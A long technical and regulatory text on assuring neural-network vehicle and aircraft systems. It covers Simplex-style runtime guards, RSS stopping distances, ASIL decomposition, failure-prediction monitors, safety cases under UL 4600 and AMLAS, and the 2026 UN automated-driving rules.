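*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program is allowed to rearrange a list but not to add, change or delete anything. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always right, however bad the fast program is.

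A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether it is correct. But the monitor only has to determine whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts all others. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, and its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle.

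### When the guard has to brake

For the braking car, the simple controller applies full braking, and the switching rule follows from the stopping distance. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $d$ the gap to a stationary obstacle and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the time until the brakes act if the guard waits for its next check, including the delay in the brakes themselves. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ during this time. The guard can leave it in control as long as

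$$d \;>\; v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms together give the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. If the condition held at the previous check but fails at this one, the car can still stop in time as long as it brakes now.

At 50 km/h, with $\rho$ = 0.3 seconds, $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 8 metres per second squared, the guard has to brake 18 metres from the obstacle. On a wet road with half the deceleration, this distance rises to 32 metres. A guard that cannot measure the road's grip has to use the wet-road value, so on dry roads it will often brake when the complex controller could still have avoided the obstacle more gently.

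Many machines have no such simple formula. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes guards that calculate which states the machine could reach while it is running, and switch to a backup if any of those states is dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that this calculation can take too much memory and computing time for a small real-time computer.

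The researchers built a simpler guard for a rover that a neural network drives through corridors. The guard uses only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when the obstacle is closer, and it stops the rover when the obstacle is closer still. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. It also limited the speed when the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. However, they made the zones that trigger the guard smaller at the rover's sides than a cautious design would require, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

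### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye extended the stopping rule to traffic in 2017, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front and $b_f$ the hardest braking it is assumed capable of. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero. When the gap falls below the minimum, the following car has to brake at a rate of at least $b$ until the gap is safe again. Other rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places where parked cars block the view. If every road user obeys the rules, no collisions occur. The proof resembles a barrier certificate, because each safe state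 leads only to other safe states.

A monitor can enforce these rules without examining the network that plans the car's movements. It needs only positions, speeds and a few constants, but the safe gap depends heavily on those constants. If both cars travel at 50 km/h and the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 6 metres when the following car's braking is also set at 8. When it is set at only 4, the gap grows to 20 metres, and other drivers may keep cutting into it. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such models should include, but does not set their values.

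RSS also doesn't prevent every collision. A car can obey all the rules and still hit someone who breaks them, and the proof fails if the car's sensors miss a pedestrian or misjudge the distance.

### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 gives developers a reason to build such guards. Under a procedure called ASIL decomposition, they may meet one ASIL D requirement with two components developed at lower levels, either both at ASIL B or one at C and the other at A. They may also keep one component at ASIL D and develop the other under ordinary quality management. In a Simplex design, the guard could be developed at ASIL D and the network without an ASIL. Decomposition relaxes only the development methods, not the numerical limits on random hardware faults.

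*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the two conditions: each component must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Independence means that no fault in one component can spread to the other. For example, the network's program must not overwrite the guard's memory or keep the processor so busy that the guard runs late. It also means that no single event can disable both. The usual causes of such a joint failure are a shared power supply, clock, sensor or software library. Nesti and colleagues ran the rover's network and guard on one chip, but used a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts, to give each its own processor cores and memory.

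Perception components have difficulty meeting the requirement that each suffice alone. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In a simplified example, radar, camera and lidar each have their own channel, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request it. Every channel sometimes misses an obstacle, so none is sufficient alone. The developers therefore cannot lower the integrity level of any channel, even though the vote protects the car from a fault in any one of them.

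Splitting works better when the guard needs no perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that could turn the wheel too hard for any driver to react. A simple limiter on the steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents this whatever the network commands. The driver can correct gentler errors, so the rest of the system usually needs no ASIL.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and implausible outputs

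A monitor can also check whether the network is likely to be right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of check on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are inside the operational design domain. The second measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images with values that are rare in the training data. The third rejects a detection if the values in the network's last layer are unlike those for correct detections.

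The network made an error on 20% of 2,212 simulated images. The table gives the share of these errors each check caught and the share of correctly processed images it rejected.

| Check | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual network values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Some of these rejections are defensible, because an aircraft outside its design domain should not rely on the network even if the network is right. But a system that misses half the errors and is unavailable so often would be little use to a pilot. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

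They also added artificial effects such as fog and blur to the images. In the thickest fog, the second check reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 29% to 1%, but it also rejected two-thirds of all images even though the network had processed them correctly. With a moderate blur, like that of frosted glass, it caught only about a sixth of the errors.

Missed objects are especially hard to detect from a network's output, because there may be no detection to examine. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor on the internal values of a lidar detector over several frames. The detector missed at least one road user in 15% of test frames, counting only a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. When the monitor was set to catch half of these frames, it also raised false alarms on 24% of the frames without a miss. When it was set to catch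 95%, it raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without a miss. The detector's own confidence was a worse warning signal than random guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high score.

The best recent result comes from *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), whose monitor compares the detector with DINO, a second network trained on a broad range of images. The monitor learns to convert each network's internal values into a list of 64 numbers, so that the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. In the images that the monitor accepted when set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people.

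Given one image with a missed person and one without, this monitor ranks the first as riskier 93% of the time. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did so only 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Detectors often miss people in ordinary photographs, so unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. However, the monitor helped much less in rain, snow and fog, the conditions in which the fifth claim is most likely to fail. There, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

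Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a monitor that applies the brakes, because at 30 frames a second it means 5,400 false alarms an hour. A manufacturer could require alarms on many consecutive frames, or respond to an alarm by slowing down gently or relying more on radar. Simple rules about speed, location and time of day are more dependable, and engineers can verify them. Such rules would keep a daylight detector from operating at night, but wouldn't reveal that it had missed someone in a grey coat.

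### Safety Nets: finding the errors in advance

If a network has few inputs and a table lists the right answers, engineers can look for the network's errors before installing it. Christensen and colleagues did this for a collision avoidance network, using the comparison described earlier. They stored a correction wherever the network disagreed with its table, and called the resulting system a Safety Net. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored for that point, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice. They built one Safety Net for turns and one for climbs and descents.

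| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Both systems fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the aircraft needs only one a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the second system to about 20 MiB. They also point out that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, because the check covers every input the program can use. A worse network would only lengthen the list of corrections.

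The guarantee depends on rounding inputs to grid points. In the turning system, neighbouring grid values for each angle are 9 degrees apart on average. The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points instead, so a Safety Net that matches the table perfectly can still give different advice from the original.

The size of the input space also limits the method. The simplified turning system, which fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, needs 54,000 grid points for each network. Covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion. The method cannot work for camera images, because there is no table of right answers and no computer could go through all possible images.

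### A guard against missed pedestrians

The main objection to relying on a guard is that guarding against missed pedestrians requires detecting pedestrians, the task that made the network hard to certify. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. For example, each of BMW's three channels uses a neural network.

In SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the radar could guard against the network's misses only if it could trigger braking without confirmation from the network. But the car would then also brake for traffic cones, which the network is there to prevent.

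One reply is to give the guard an easier task. It doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian if it brakes for anything solid in the car's path, and lidar can measure the distance to an object without identifying it. The rover's guard works this way. But on a street, the guard also has to tell solid objects from spray, exhaust fumes and drifting plastic bags, and predict whether a person on the pavement is about to step out.

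A lower speed further simplifies the guard's task. At 25 km/h, the braking formula gives a distance of 6 metres on a dry road instead of 18, so the guard can ignore everything farther away. Manufacturers can also limit where the system operates. BMW's system is for motorway traffic jams, where pedestrians are rare.

The crash in Tempe suggests that even an imperfect guard can be worth having. Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash for the US National Transportation Safety Board with this system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The factory system didn't share the flaws in Uber's software, though it was not certified to detect every pedestrian.

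These replies justify adding a guard but not treating the network as harmless, because at normal street speeds no guard can yet detect obstacles reliably enough to meet an ASIL D requirement on its own without braking needlessly.

### Failures that sensors and networks share

Several sensors together may be reliable enough even if no single one is, provided that they rarely fail at the same time. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Testing the whole car to reach the same estimate would take about 100 times as many encounters as testing the individual sensors.

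Suppose a single cause blinds two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The vote then fails about ten times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only a 10% chance of including such a case, so the developers would probably not notice the problem.

Two systems can fail from the same cause. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it. A backup can also depend on the same conditions as the system it replaces. If a car loses steering control on ice, it may also be unable to stop safely, because the brakes need the same grip.

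*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers faults in software and calibration. If the car has an incorrect record of where its sensors point, it places objects in the wrong position even though each sensor appears healthy. A frozen or delayed image can also corrupt the combined picture before any comparison takes place.

Using different networks on the same camera gives even less protection. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers with different structures misclassified the same images far more often than expected by chance. BMW's developers train the networks for their three channels on separate data to make joint failures less likely. This is sensible, but someone still has to measure how often the channels fail together, especially in situations that are hard for all of them.

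### When stopping does harm

A monitor also needs a safe response to trigger, and switching off or stopping isn't always safe. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a function becomes safe when it is switched off. This assumption holds for cruise control with an attentive driver. But a driverless car in the fast lane has to keep steering and an aircraft has to keep flying, so their backups must be able to take over control for a while.

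Even a cautious manoeuvre can injure someone if the car's software misclassifies the situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

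False alarms are also a hazard. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla cars braking without reason. None of the complaints reported a crash, but such braking can be fatal. Werling and colleagues therefore treat unnecessary hard braking as a separate hazard with its own integrity level, which is one reason BMW's example requires two votes out of three. A guard that brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle would miss fewer people but brake needlessly more often.

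The harm a guard may do depends on how often it acts. Suppose it prevents one collision in 10,000 hours and brakes needlessly once in 100 hours. It makes 100 needless stops for every collision prevented. If one needless stop in 1,000 injures somebody, the guard causes one injury for every ten collisions prevented. If one in 50 does, the guard causes two injuries for every collision prevented, and the car would probably be safer without it.

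Frequent false alarms can also lead developers to weaken a safeguard. Uber did this when it programmed its self-driving cars to delay emergency braking for one second, which was most of the time left before the impact in the Tempe crash.

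## The safety case and the approval of vehicles

An authority deciding whether to approve or reject the pedestrian detector may receive proofs for small sets of images, test results, timing measurements and driving records. The usual way to reach a decision from this evidence is through a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, also rely on them.

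### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "within 50 metres, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians in daylight". Evidence is a record that somebody can inspect, such as the results of a test in which the detector missed 5% of the pedestrians in 10,000 images. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the test images resemble what the camera will see on the road, so the miss rate there should be about the same. This argument is weaker than the evidence, but developers can easily present the evidence in detail and leave the argument unstated.

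A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the safety case. If the detector misses 12% of pedestrians in a second test, the claim is in doubt. If 600 of the images have the wrong label, the evidence is in doubt. If all the images date from June, the count may be right but show little about how the detector performs in low winter sun, so the argument fails. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers who have worked on safety cases for decades, recommend recording each doubt and its answer in the safety case. The developer can collect more evidence, narrow the claim (to summer daylight, say) or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

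### A safety case for the braking car

The top claim for the town car is that its emergency braking is acceptably safe in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The six claims support it as follows.

| Claim | Main support | Kind of support | A defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification captures safe behaviour | Hazard analysis, reviewed lists of people and situations | Judgement | Nobody listed a person who has fallen in the road |
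| 2. The network meets the specification | Miss rates on labelled images, robustness proofs around a few of them | Test, with some proof | The test images come from the same towns as the training images |
| 3. The machine is then safe | Proof that the car stops in time if detection works, trials on a track | Proof and test | The proof assumes dry-road braking |
| 4. The deployed network behaves as the verified one did | Comparison of outputs on recorded images | Test | A new compiler version changed the rounding |
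| 5. Operation stays within the assumed conditions | Verified rules on speed and time of day, a monitor for unfamiliar images | Proof for the rules, test for the monitor | A dirty lens in daylight breaks none of the rules |
| 6. The remaining failures are rare enough | Driving records, a statistical limit | Field data and judgement | Most of the miles used older software |

Proofs could support the second and fourth claims much more strongly for a network as small as those of ACAS Xu, but for a camera network with seven million weights, most of the evidence comes from tests.

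The top claim holds only if all six supporting claims hold, so doubts about them add up. If assessors are 95% confident of each claim and the doubts are independent, they can be only 74% confident that all six hold. To be 95% confident overall, they would need more than 99% confidence in each. However good the proofs are, overall confidence can't exceed confidence in the weakest claim, which for this car is probably the first or the sixth. A manufacturer with money for one more study should usually spend it on the weakest claim, even if another proof would look more impressive.

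The developer also has to defend the step from the six claims to the top one. If drivers come to trust the braking system and look at the road less, the detector will miss no more pedestrians than before, but more of the misses will end in a collision, because the driver was the main safeguard when that happened. The developer has to show that the estimate of harm in the sixth claim allows for this, or add a claim about drivers.

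### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, with Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University as its main author. Most of it is long lists of topics for a safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended, along with common mistakes. Koopman summarises these lists as "Did you think of that?" A developer may leave out many items but has to give a reason. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design or test.

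UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in operation. For the detector, one indicator could be how often radar tracks a moving object for a full second before the network reports a pedestrian. If the safety case relies on a rate of one in 1,000 encounters and the fleet records five in 1,000, a claim is false, and the developer can find this out before anyone is hurt.

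The lists help people remember hazards they might otherwise overlook, such as the fallen pedestrian in the table. They are a weaker measure of quality, because a developer can address every item but do so badly. The assessor checks that the case is complete and well reasoned, while others decide how much risk is acceptable.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is narrower. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021 as a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained network. Its six stages are:

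1. Define the network's role in the system and the safety requirements it inherits.
2. Turn these into requirements on the network's performance and robustness.
3. Collect data, and justify that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Train the network, and record why the developers chose this design.
5. Verify it with data that the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

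Each stage of AMLAS has a template for the argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. In the fifth stage, they can use both tests and formal verification as evidence. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, which is why its requirements, data and test results are available in such detail. AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so anything missed in the hazard analysis will also be missing from the network's safety case.

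The British consortium MISRA, known for its rules on writing C code, has also broadened its guidance on safety cases. Its 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) treats personal transport as a service and organises the claims by phase of a vehicle's life, from development and manufacturing to operation and decommissioning.

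### What the UN rules of 2026 require

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share a technical basis. Both apply to automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task within their operational design domain. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these include systems that let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over again.

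The town car has an attentive driver, so it is outside their scope. Its emergency braking comes under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 152, which relies on fixed track tests, such as one with a dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h. If the manufacturer makes the car driverless, the same detector becomes part of an automated driving system and of a much larger safety case.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system: documented responsibilities and procedures for finding and handling risks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* explains that auditors examine this system, which must cover the whole life cycle. The audit assesses the company rather than the car, and can establish, for instance, that somebody has the authority to stop a release.

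Evidence about the car comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that each test environment is credible. If a simulator draws people with sharper outlines than a real camera records, the car's pedestrian detector may find all of them in a million simulated crossings and miss some on the street. Engineers can check for this by running the same crossing in the simulator and on a track and comparing the detector's scores. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a June 2026 amendment that would also require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain.

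The safety case sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The authority or its assessor reviews the case and may run confirmatory tests.

The manufacturer has to monitor its cars after sale and report what happens. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. It also wants companies to report miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them.

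Crashes are rare, so regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of several candidate indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is good enough for spotting a trend across a fleet but of little use for judging any single event.

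Cars also need a data recorder. A May 2026 proposal for the GTR, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified recording camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In the Tempe crash, the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a recording of this length would have covered the crash from first detection onwards.

### The competent and careful driver

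The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, had already used this comparison, and its guidance gives figures for how a skilled driver responds when another car cuts in. This driver perceives the risk in 0.4 seconds, starts to brake 0.75 seconds later and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

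At 50 km/h, the model driver covers 16 metres before braking and at least another 13 before stopping, and so would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 25 metres ahead. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard could stop within 17 metres. A system that only matched the model would therefore meet the standard but hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. However, a careful driver may slow down in advance after seeing a ball roll between parked cars, which the reaction times don't capture.

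The new rules allow more than one model. Under a draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the comparison, and no single approach is presumed better. A British proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, names two possible approaches. One compares the system with a reference driver, like the one above, and the other looks at how the system behaves.

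The consumer group Consumer Reports considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, makes the same objection, saying that the January draft defined neither the baseline nor how to demonstrate equivalence. It also points out that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough.

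### Neural networks and proofs in the UN rules

The official summaries of the two instruments and the draft guidance mention neither neural networks nor formal verification. The summary of the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the means of validation. The drafters did discuss AI. In December 2025, two industry associations submitted a paper to clarify a statement in the draft about the use of AI.

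Japan raised the subject again in October 2026, proposing a study of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs lists the concerns as limited insight into how such a model decides and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan plans to identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

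As under the ISO and aviation standards, a manufacturer could still offer a proof about its network as part of the evidence.

### Legal force and dates

The two UN instruments belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The regulation is binding on members that apply it, and members recognise each other's approvals. GTR No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech describes a GTR as a non-binding template, because each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

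The forum adopted both during its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later, but in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object to the regulation. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The guidance document will probably follow, as the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

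| Rules | Who decides before sale | Yardstick | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority | No unreasonable risk, at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Members may object until late January 2027 |
| GTR No. 26 | Depends on national law | The same | Adopted, but without force until a country puts it into law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Overall risk no higher than with comparable manually driven vehicles | In force, as amended |
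| US federal law | The manufacturer | Federal vehicle standards, none of them specific to automated driving | In force, with new voluntary guidance in preparation |

The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current amended version dates from 24 March 2026. The original version covered driverless vehicles within a predefined area, driverless vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in car parks. It already combined performance requirements and tests with a safety management system, documents from the manufacturer and reporting once vehicles are in service.

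Under the EU definition, risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose ordinary taxis in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and careful, competent drivers have two. Driverless taxis with three would not pose an unreasonable risk under the EU definition, but they would fall short of the UN comparison with careful, competent drivers.

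An annex to the 2022 text also gives an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Numerical criteria like this are rare in this field. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet it takes 30 million hours without a death, or about 16 months for the fleet of 3,000 cars in the earlier example. A manufacturer can't accumulate that many hours before it has approval to sell, so at that stage it can only argue that its vehicles will meet the criterion.

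The United States, which relies on self-certification, has no federal standard for the automated driver itself. In *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025), NHTSA stated that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist" and proposed a voluntary programme of evaluation and oversight. On 31 July 2026 it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs gives the closing date as 31 July 2027.

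US law makes a safety case hard to adopt as a federal vehicle standard, because such standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests a separate regulation for documentation, which NHTSA could audit without approving each system before sale. It argues that no country yet has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as those proposed in the draft GTR. The Alliance is arguing partly in its own interest, but an authority with a handful of machine learning specialists would struggle to examine several thousand pages on a neural network that processes camera images.

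### For and against arguing one's own case

In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims, the evidence and many of the criteria for judging them. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The January draft required an independent review, but according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, it did not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

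Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will gather supporting evidence and overlook the rest, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the work as paperwork.

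Recording defeaters is a partial remedy. It helps most when the person looking for them benefits from finding them, and an employee close to a launch date may not benefit.

A safety case also has no pass mark, so two authorities can read the same one and reach different decisions. Under the 1958 Agreement, an approval from the more lenient authority counts in every country that applies the regulation.

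The main defence of safety cases is that fixed tests have failed too. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A neural network can also pass a test and then fail on the road, even if its developers do not intend to cheat. If they train it on thousands of images of the standard test dummy, it will brake for the dummy but may still miss a person with an umbrella.

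Fixed tests go out of date as designs change, and a short list of them can't cover the range of situations a vehicle meets in a city. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

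### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 Waymo cars after a video from Atlanta showed one of them driving around such a bus while children were getting off. The car had stopped at first. Austin's school district told Waymo and NHTSA that the company's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, in one case just after a child had crossed in front of the car.

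In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over software that it had already replaced with a new version by 17 November. The district reported further violations after that date, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

The school bus incidents strongly support the critics' argument. The rule to stop for a school bus is old and well known, and an authority could have tested compliance on a track in an afternoon. The first public evidence came from a bystander's video and the cameras on Austin's buses, so oversight that relied only on the manufacturer's reports might have started later. The incidents also show a weakness in comparing average risk. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and nobody reported an injury from the bus incidents. A safety case based only on crash rates could therefore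 have been logically sound while the cars kept passing stopped school buses.

But a single fixed test might not have caught the fault. The Atlanta car did stop, so it would have passed a test that ended once it was stationary. Monitoring in service revealed the problem, as defenders of the UN approach would expect, and also showed that the first remedy had not fully worked.

No US authority had approved a safety case for these cars before they went into service, so the episode can't show how well such a review works. It does suggest combining the two approaches. An authority could require a safety case and also run its own tests of basic legal duties, with unannounced variations. The UN rules allow this through confirmatory tests, but the January draft left these optional for each country.

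### What a software update requires

Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs an audited process for software updates and must check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which extends the approval or requires a new one. An identification number for the approved software lets inspectors check whether a car runs it. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles also define such a number.

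Suppose the manufacturer retrains the pedestrian detector because it misses too many wheelchair users. The braking rules and the car's hardware stay the same, but every weight in the network may change. In the safety case, the first claim gains a requirement about wheelchair users. The proofs and test results for the second claim no longer apply, nor does the comparison for the fourth. The stopping proof for the third claim remains valid if the new network still meets the detection limits assumed in the proof. A monitor that examines the network's internal values needs new thresholds. For the sixth claim, the manufacturer can replay recorded drives and count how many decisions have changed.

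There is no settled rule for how much change should require a new approval. A draft UN resolution on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, but its effect depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. The UN working group on automated driving expects at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those amendments could set a clearer threshold. The number of changed weights would be a poor threshold for a neural network, because compression changes nearly all the weights but may alter few decisions. The number of braking decisions that change per hour of recorded driving would be a more relevant measure.

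The practical difficulty is that developers can update software faster than an authority can review it. If a review takes three months and the developer improves its software every month, cars will run versions with known faults while the authority reviews the fixes. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer describe planned changes, and the tests they must pass, in advance. An update that stays within the plan then needs no new application. A car regulator could do the same for retraining on more images, as long as the plan also specified which results would stop the release.

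In the United States, a carmaker can update a car's software without approval as long as the car still complies with the federal standards. An update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, even when cars download it over the air, and the company must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. The notice describes the defect and the remedy, but NHTSA does not have to test the remedy before cars drive with it.
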